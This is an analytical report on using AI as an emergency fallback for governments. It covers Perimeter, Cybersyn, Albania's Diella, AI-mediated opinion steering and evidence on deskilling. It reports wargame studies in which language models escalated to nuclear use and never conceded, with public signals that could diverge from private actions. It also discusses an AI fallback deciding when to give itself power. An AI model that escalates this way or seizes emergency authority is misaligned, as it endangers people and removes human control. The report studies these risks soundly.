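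Small biases in an AI mediator can also spread. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI system alters the opinions users express and receive. Because users influence each other, a slight bias in the system can build up until it shifts the opinion of the whole network. The researchers also found a bias against abortion in the explanations of posts that the AI model Grok provides on the social network X, and traced it to specific design choices. A mediator serving a whole country would similarly stand between people, and during an emergency few of them would have time to compare its summaries with what others had actually said.

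The losers' consent experiment is a more worrying example. To make each defeat believable, Fulay and colleagues showed participants profiles whose average support matched a predetermined result. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. Participants therefore saw an unrepresentative selection of real voices. This was reasonable for an experiment, and it increased trust in decisions that nobody had made.

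Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real. One decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recorded voice in the display. A government that wanted people to accept a false election result could use the same method, and the people it deceived might feel unusually well informed. They could not detect the deception from the display itself. Someone outside the government would need access to all the votes and interviews, and the skill to check how the system had selected them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such systems.

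## Can AI exercise authority when a government cannot act?

A mediator can help people accept a decision, but somebody still has to make it. Governments already have human fallbacks for when the usual decision-maker cannot act. When a president dies, a deputy takes over. After Belgium's election in June 2010, the outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers for the 541 days the parties needed to form a government. They kept public services going and, with parliament's support, sent aircraft to the war in Libya.

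An automated system is more useful when these arrangements also fail. Three countries have planned or built such systems, but none handed a government's authority to a machine. The Soviet Union built one in case its leaders were dead, Chile used one when a strike cut off supplies, and Albania has promised one because people do not trust its officials.

### Perimeter

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles might kill them before they could order a response. Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, was meant to send the order even if they were killed. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from retired officers and engineers, whose accounts differ on some details.

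In the usual account, Perimeter was inactive until the leadership switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored its links to the military command and used sensors to detect the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

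Perimeter automated the detection of an attack and the delivery of the order, but leaders chose whether to switch it on, and the officers chose whether to launch. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, planners considered and rejected a version with no officers.

Perimeter has never faced the attack it was built for, but Yarynich thought it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning of an attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. A central bank's promise to lend can similarly calm depositors without any lending. But Bagehot wanted lenders to announce their promise, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could reassure only the people who knew about it.

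### Cybersyn and the October strike

In 1971, Chile's socialist government was taking over much of the country's industry and hired Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run it. Beer's Project Cybersyn linked factories to a computer in Santiago by telex, a network of machines that sent typed messages. Software was meant to compare each factory's daily figures with the expected range and warn its managers of anything unusual. If they did not solve the problem within an agreed time, the warning would go to the next level of management.

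Much of this was unfinished in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Food and fuel ran short. The telex network already worked, so officials used it to find out what each area lacked, which roads were open and where they could send the trucks still running. It carried about 2,000 messages a day. Supporters have often claimed that it let about 200 trucks do the work of 40,000. That is hard to believe literally, but officials clearly found the network useful.

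The network helped a government that was short of information, and people made all the decisions. It could not settle the strike, which ended in early November after President Salvador Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet. The strikers wanted to stop the government from functioning normally, so by keeping supplies moving, the network also helped the government defeat them. An AI fallback that kept a contested government running would likewise help it against its opponents, even if the AI only scheduled trucks.

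### Albania's AI minister

Albania's Diella addresses lost trust, the kind of failure hardest to repair from outside. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's public services website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". According to Firstpost, Rama said ministries would gradually hand over to Diella the power to award tenders.

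Diella has not yet taken over that power. Five months after the appointment, Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, described it as still technically a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. On 17 November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Diella would collect companies' records from more than 40 public registers and oversee how specifications are written, price limits are set and bids are evaluated. But people would still make the decisions, according to the government press office's account (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn 2027 (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*).

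In the same speech, Rama said that contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in 2025. If those figures are right, Albania made most of that progress through ordinary reform, since Diella had no authority over tenders.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the presidential decrees that created the post. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, mainly because it found it had no power to review those provisions. It also stated that a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, as translated in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). In its full reasoning, published a month later, the court treats Diella as a program for processing procurement data. Because Diella is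 not a person, the rules on who may hold office and on conflicts of interest do not apply to it. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Eight days after the court published its reasoning, a headline from Albania's public broadcaster still described "Minister Diella" presenting the new procurement model (Kalemi, 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*).

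Using software to award tenders also means trusting the people who run it. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had indicted no one, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract for Diella is not one of those tenders. Still, someone who wanted to fix a tender run by Diella could bribe whoever maintains the system instead of a ministry.

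### Language models as national leaders

No government has let a language model make its decisions in a real crisis, but researchers have tried it in games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up their weapons, and in rare cases they used nuclear ones. The most capable of these models was GPT-4, which is far behind current systems.

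In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. On each turn, both sides acted at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers to rank them. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew.

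The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones are aimed at the enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

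The last column represents three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about first strikes, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. According to the paper's main text, the accident rule turned two lesser choices into all-out war, but three footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice.

Over more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position. Human leaders have sometimes done better, as in 1962, when Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba and John F. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American ones from Turkey. A fallback that could not concede anything would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis and of little use in a strike or a budget dispute.

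Deadlines also changed how GPT-5.2 behaved. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%, partly because those models had come to predict restraint. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario. A fallback would mostly act when time was short, so a government that tested a model only in unhurried exercises could learn little about how it would behave close to a deadline.

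The experiment has important limits. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in the scenario may have caused part of the change. Some of the instructions encouraged boldness, for example by describing one side's leader as tolerant of risk. The models had no reason to think that their mistakes would destroy real cities. No humans played, so the results do not show that people would have been more careful, though Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. All these models are now out of date, and newer ones might behave better or worse.

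### What counts as human control

Nobumasa Akiyama, a disarmament specialist at Hitotsubashi University, argues that automation can stabilise a nuclear standoff only under meaningful human control, according to the University of Birmingham. He fears that without such control, escalation will be built into the system.

A serious argument for automating retaliation is that an enemy may doubt a human leader would retaliate, but has no reason to doubt a machine that nobody can stop. Payne cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. Danielsson and Uthemann defend automatic lending similarly. But although a central bank can ask for its money back if it lends by mistake, a country cannot recall missiles it has launched by mistake.

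On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

Petrov's case supports Akiyama and also shows that "meaningful" has to include some way to judge the machine's report independently. Petrov had a few minutes to think, his own reason to doubt the machine, and colleagues at other stations whose radar showed nothing. Perimeter's duty officers would have had much less, because they would have been cut off from their commanders, with little to check the sensors against. A person in the chain is therefore a weak safeguard if that person knows only what the machine reports.

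Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, a senior American defence official said that a human remained in the loop for every such decision.

### Who decides that the government has failed?

Establishing that a government has failed is much harder than using software to detect that a server has stopped responding. Someone who wants power may also have a motive to claim that the government has failed.

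In June 1950, Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, secretly agreed a plan with another general. If a nuclear attack cut off contact with the president and the air force's alternate headquarters, LeMay's command would take control of the atomic bombs in storage. LeMay later doubted that he would have retaliated if only Washington had been hit, but said he "would not have waited until half the country were destroyed". He would therefore have decided for himself how much destruction, between those two points, justified retaliation.

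A more precise trigger can be easier to abuse. In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut off his telephones. They announced that he was too ill to govern and that the vice president had taken over. The coup collapsed within three days, largely because crowds and parts of the army refused to go along with it. Suppose an AI fallback had been set to take over if the president became unreachable or the vice president certified him unable to serve. The plotters would have met both conditions on the first day. Unlike some of the soldiers, the AI would probably have followed their orders, unless its designers had anticipated a coup.

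An AI system could judge whether the government had failed, which would take the decision away from ambitious officials. But the system would then be deciding when to give itself power, and an enemy could try to activate it by jamming communications or feeding it false reports.

Control over the AI model may matter more than control over what triggers its emergency authority. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, points out that companies own and run today's AI agents and can change them at any time. It gives the example of a citizen who asks an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. It is unclear whether the agent would serve the citizen or the company. A government that had given such an agent emergency powers would face the same problem on a larger scale, because the company could change how the agent governed through a software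 update. Running the model on the government's own computers would remove the company's control, but would give the same power to the officials in charge of those computers.

### Laws, keyholders and advice

A legislature could settle some of this in advance. The 25th Amendment to the US Constitution lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve. If the president disputes this and the vice president and cabinet insist, Congress decides, and a two-thirds vote of both houses is needed to keep the president from resuming power. A law on AI fallbacks could likewise let one group activate the system and another overrule it, and could list what the system may do in the meantime.

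Such a law would give the fallback some legitimacy, because elected representatives would have debated it before anyone knew who would benefit. But it would not cover every crisis. The 25th Amendment works only if Congress can meet, and in 1866 the British government had to suspend its own banking law during a panic. If other courts follow Albania's, the law would also have to leave public powers with a human office-holder, who would be responsible for what the system did.

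Another safeguard is to require several people to agree before the fallback starts. Suppose five people each hold a key. In a real emergency, each has a 10% chance of being unreachable. When there is no emergency, each has a 10% chance of being willing to help someone seize power. If these chances are independent, the number of keys required has the following effect.

| Keys required out of five | Chance that the fallback cannot start when needed | Chance that enough keyholders would start it wrongly |
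|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring three keys out of five looks like a good compromise here, but its safety depends mostly on the keyholders being independent of each other. An attack on the capital could put all five out of reach if they lived there. If one party had appointed all of them, they might all help with the same coup. Keyholders from different regions, parties and branches of government would be safer, although they might disagree about whether there was an emergency.

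Dividing power among several AI agents, which might seem safer than giving it to one, could leave them as deadlocked as the parliament they replace. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes one informal experiment that suggests this risk, in which a set of agents with different goals was asked to govern itself. The agents' constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done.

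The most cautious option is to let AI advise and leave every decision to people. Cybersyn's telex network did less than that and was still useful. Advice can help an overwhelmed government, which still has officials to take it, but not a government whose leaders are dead or cannot agree. Leaving every decision to people is also slow. The essay argues that requiring a human signature on every decision would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, and that governments should work out which decisions need one. In an emergency, those would presumably include any use of force and anything that cannot be undone.

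### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies have recently argued about whether people should ever hand such decisions to AI. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. It cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

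Supporters of letting AI exercise authority argue that if it can prevent disasters better than any person, people will die because humans insisted on staying in charge. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people would want AI to take over decisions where lives and safety were at stake. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

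Executives at Anthropic's rivals disagreed with the idea, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Critics worry that people could give up one decision after another because the machine is better at each, until they control very little.

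Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which might also make decisions faster. He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting AI complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable.

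Anthropic's CEO also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026), although Castro writes that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight of AI.

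All these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and they have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. They disagree less about the principle than the headlines suggest, since nobody in the dispute publicly defended letting AI govern. The comparison with self-driving cars is also weaker than it seems. Statistics can show which driver is better because almost everyone agrees on what a safe journey is, but they can't settle disagreements about what a government should do.

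Amodei's distinction is a good starting point for a fallback, but a crisis can turn a task into a decision about how to govern. Paying salaries from an approved list is a task. If the money covers only half the salaries, somebody has to decide whether nurses or soldiers wait, and a payroll system that makes that choice is governing, even if its contract describes the work differently. A fallback meant to perform only tasks therefore has to recognise such choices and have somebody to refer them to.

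### Governments with the most to gain

Peri-Khan Aqrawi-Whitcomb, a specialist in crisis governance, thinks struggling public institutions have the most to gain from AI because their staff are already overstretched. In *Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026), she argues that these institutions are also the least able to recover when a system goes wrong. A rich government can hire auditors, lawyers and security specialists, and pay for spare systems. Much of the usual advice on governing AI assumes that people can audit a system, appeal its decisions and correct it once it is in use. Doing so requires working connections, complete records and trained officials, which a crisis may remove.

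Her main example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, which suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. The region's digital payroll program serves more than 800,000 public employees, pensioners and others, and could one day include AI. She asks whether anyone could question, pause or override the system if a drone strike had cut the connection and the records were incomplete. Even without formal authority, the system could do harm by automatically flagging a salary payment and delaying it.

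The same attacks that weaken a government can disable its AI. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the company advised customers to move their work out of the region. A ministry with few technical staff would find that hard to do quickly.

Aqrawi-Whitcomb wants these governments to settle who can pause the system or reverse its decisions before they sign a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Once a system pays everyone's salary, the government has lost most of its bargaining power. She does not want these governments to go without AI, because that could leave them even further behind.

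## What does reliance do to people's care, skill and ability to correct errors?

People can pause or overrule an automated system only if they are paying attention, know how to do the work themselves and can tell that something has gone wrong. Relying on a fallback may weaken each of these in a different way. People may take less care as soon as they expect the fallback to rescue them, even if it never runs. They lose skill only if a machine takes over work they would otherwise have practised. And they may miss a machine's mistakes even when they are careful and skilled.

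### Taking less care

Economists have studied moral hazard most closely in deposit insurance. Suppose a bank's owners put in 5 of their own money, take 100 in insured deposits, and find an investment with an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 30. The investment loses 5 on average, but the owners make 7.5 on average because they keep the whole gain and can lose only their own 5. The insurer pays the other 25 when the investment fails. Insurance also removes the depositors' reason to ask what the bank is doing with their money.

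Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) looked for this effect in 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis, especially if coverage was generous, banks could set their own interest rates and legal institutions were weak. Countries with fragile banks may also be more likely to adopt insurance, so this kind of comparison cannot establish whether insurance caused the crises.

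Deposit insurance is supposed to prevent panics, but it can also lead banks to take more risk, and a long-run average combines the two effects. Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu (2014) separated them using data on 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk. During the crisis, banks in countries with insurance were safer than banks elsewhere. Over the whole period, the harm was larger than the benefit, but good supervision reduced the harm.

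The bank run model from Danielsson and Uthemann can show when a guarantee does more good than harm. In the earlier example with only AI investors, a central bank's promise lowered the crisis threshold from 0.50 to 0.33. If resilience is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, crises occur in 50% of cases without the promise and 33% with it. Now suppose that the promise makes banks careless, so that resilience only ranges from 0 to a lower maximum, *R*. The chance of a crisis with the promise is then

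0.33/*R*

This reaches 50% when *R* is about 0.67, so the promise prevents more crises than it causes unless it makes banks at least a third weaker. A promise that investors only half believed lowered the threshold to 0.43, and it would cause as many crises as it prevented at an *R* of 0.86. If banks relied on that promise more than their depositors did, it could easily do more harm than good.

Moral hazard should be strongest where people control the risk and lose little when the fallback has to act. A bank can choose riskier loans and leave the losses to others. Auto-GCAS, which automatically steers an F-16 away from the ground, gives pilots little reason to fly carelessly, because they die if it fails. A network that banks share during power cuts will not make the cuts more likely, although some banks might stop buying their own generators.

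Politicians may have even more reason than bankers to put off repairs. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared disaster spending with presidential votes in American counties and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians would gain even less from preventing failures if a fallback made those failures less painful.

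In the summer of 2011, for example, investors were demanding high interest rates to lend to Italy's government. The European Central Bank privately asked Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi for specific reforms and began buying Italian bonds a few days later. Borrowing costs fell, and within weeks the government dropped a tax on high earners it had just announced. It toughened its plans again only under renewed pressure. In Belgium, caretaker ministers may also have made delay easier. The parties finally agreed on a budget in November 2011, the day after a rating agency downgraded the country's debt.

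A guarantee can reassure people and still require something of those it protects. In September 2012, the European Central Bank offered to buy the bonds of countries that first accepted a reform programme. The promise calmed investors and borrowing costs fell, though the bank never bought any bonds under the offer.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who supervise automated factories, power plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but can automate only what they understand well enough. That leaves people with the hardest cases and the job of watching the machine in case it fails.

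Operators learn how a plant responds by controlling it every day. Once a computer does this for them, they stop practising and slowly lose their skill. But they have to take over only when something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant know how to run it by hand because they used to do so, but their successors will not have had that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give their operators the least practice.

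An AI fallback could avoid part of this problem. If it stays idle on ordinary days, people keep doing the ordinary work and lose only their practice with crises. That is still a serious loss. If a fallback had handled the last two bank runs, central bank officials might know their daily work well but not know how to manage a third run. But many fallbacks will not stay idle, because an organisation that has paid for a capable system will want to use it every day. Its staff could then lose practice with ordinary work as well.

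### Finding growths without AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling in a real job comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

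Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

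The study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. The number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

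One of the study's figures supports the critics. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with the AI on, a lower rate than they had found without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were too busy to look as carefully. Too much reliance on the AI could also explain it. In reply to letters from other doctors, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating".

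A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

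| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. However, the experienced doctors had not done better with it either, so they may hardly have relied on its prompts, which would make dependence unlikely. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained a year or more of practice by then, which could hide a small loss of skill.

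Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so deskilling may be temporary and fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors at a hospital that gave up AI would recover their skills, but they would be at their worst just after losing it, which would be a problem if the AI failed suddenly.

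Another observational study, lasting three years, also found that doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. A short period of AI use does not seem to badly damage an experienced doctor's ability to detect disease unassisted, but nobody has yet measured the effect of ten years of use.

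### Taking the AI away

Experiments can assign AI at random, which the Polish study could not, but most last only minutes or weeks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports several. In one, 585 Americans worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. An earlier version found a much bigger gap, 57% compared with 74%, but it had screened out weak participants more effectively in the group without AI.

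How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so this comparison is weaker evidence, although the groups had scored about equally beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that later skill was more closely linked to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

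Whether relying on AI weakens people's skills can depend on how the AI is designed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which about 1,000 secondary school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. The ordinary version raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

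AI can also leave people more capable. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. All the students then took tests without AI. According to Fan, those who had used it to study scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of this gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work without it.

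The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes another experiment, in which law students used AI to make sense of legal materials and later did better on work without it, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work and that the study does not show the effects of years of reliance.

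The most useful experiment for judging a fallback followed practising patent lawyers for three months. Raters scored the work without knowing who had used AI, according to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. David Autor and colleagues found that AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that, among lawyers who had used AI, only the senior ones did better in a later task without it than colleagues who had never used it. *Human Advancement* (2026), from the newsletter The Signal, puts their advantage at 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

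Yao's own study suggests that practice records may not reveal which is happening. Yao examined the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, gaining about 6% less than average. Among recent entrants who had qualified for a contest that bans AI, a shift towards the same pattern was associated with better team scores. Yao could not observe AI use directly, and the qualifying rounds may have selected people who still practised. But an employer who saw only the AI-assisted work would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

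A real outage comes closest to the situation a fallback's users would face. Yao cites a study of a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

A profession can lose a skill by not training beginners, even if its current members keep theirs. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that companies are hiring fewer junior workers because AI does the routine work that used to train them, and that today's gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. Bainbridge made the same point about successors. Fan does not think the evidence supports a claim about whole populations in either direction. The experiments that measure skill are small, and the data from millions of AI conversations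 do not show what people can do on their own.

### The enrichment paradox

With so little long-term evidence, some researchers have turned to mathematics. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how skill changes as people hand more work to AI. *H* is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate. Capability changes at the rate

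d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning, which increases with the share of tasks people still do, 1 − *D*, and with the skill they already have. It slows as they approach full competence. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill learn something. The second part is forgetting, which increases with delegation. In the baseline, the learning rate α is 0.05 and the forgetting rate β is 0.03.

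In the model, people with a capability of 0.8 who delegate 10% of their tasks gain 0.0073 per step from practice and lose 0.0024 by forgetting, so they improve. If they delegate half, they gain 0.0041 and lose 0.0120, so they get worse. A second equation makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and more still when the people around them delegate. As their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate even more. The paradox is named after this effect, in which a better AI leaves people less capable.

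Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps with an AI whose capability was 0.9. Average human capability ended at 0.127 when the AI was always available, 0.208 when it was unavailable 12% of the time, and 0.346 when it was unavailable 25% of the time. More frequent outages left the simulated people more capable because each outage forced them to practise, but even the highest result was only about a third of full competence.

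The equation helps explain the size of the effect. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting. Ignoring ε, which is small, this happens at

*H* = 1 − β*D*/[α(1 − *D*)]

With the baseline rates, *H* is above 0 only if people delegate less than 62.5% of their tasks. The simulation assumes that AI can do 70%, and if people delegate all of that, their skill keeps falling towards 0. Outages 25% of the time reduce average delegation to 52.5%, for which the formula gives 0.34, very close to the simulated 0.346. The formula also suggests that 0.127 is not a long-run level and that skill was still falling when the simulation stopped.

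The limit depends on how quickly people learn compared with how quickly they forget. Park and colleagues estimated both rates from the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries and got 0.013 for learning and 0.004 for forgetting. The last row of the table uses these rates in the formula.

| Source of the capability figure | AI always available | AI unavailable 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
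| Simulation | 0.127 | 0.346 |
| Formula, simulation's rates | 0 | 0.34 |
| Formula, rates from school scores | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Outages help in every row, but the last row describes a society that keeps most of its skill if it gets regular practice. The school scores are not a firm basis for the rates either. They run from 2003 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, and the model treats the share of people using the internet as the share of thinking they delegate. Park and colleagues accept that the scores cannot establish what caused the decline.

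The paper's other evidence on forgetting comes from four fields, with one observation each. One adjustable number can always be set to match one observation, so the good fit doesn't show that the equation is right, as the paper partly acknowledges. For colonoscopy, the paper uses the contested Polish figure, a relative fall of 21% in 12 weeks, which gives a forgetting rate of 0.02 per week. The Norwegian trial would give a rate close to 0. For aviation, the paper takes a test that 38% of pilots failed and treats it as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years. The learning rate used in the simulation doesn't come from any of the four fields.

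The paper is also inconsistent about its results. Its main text puts capability at 0.16 when AI is unavailable 5% of the time, but its supplement describes a similar run that settles near 0.35. The main text gives a recovery time of 78 steps, while the supplement gives 2,000. The paper warns that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but by its own equation, people with no skill who gave up AI completely would reach a capability of 0.5 in about 92 steps, less than half the length of the simulation.

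The model is still useful for showing how a fallback that almost never fails could leave people helpless when it does. Its recommendation that people practice is much better supported than its numbers. The model also leaves out the harm an outage causes. Turning off a payment system a quarter of the time would keep its operators well practiced, but people couldn't rely on it to pay their rent. Drills could provide some of the same practice without that harm.

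### Skills people can afford to lose

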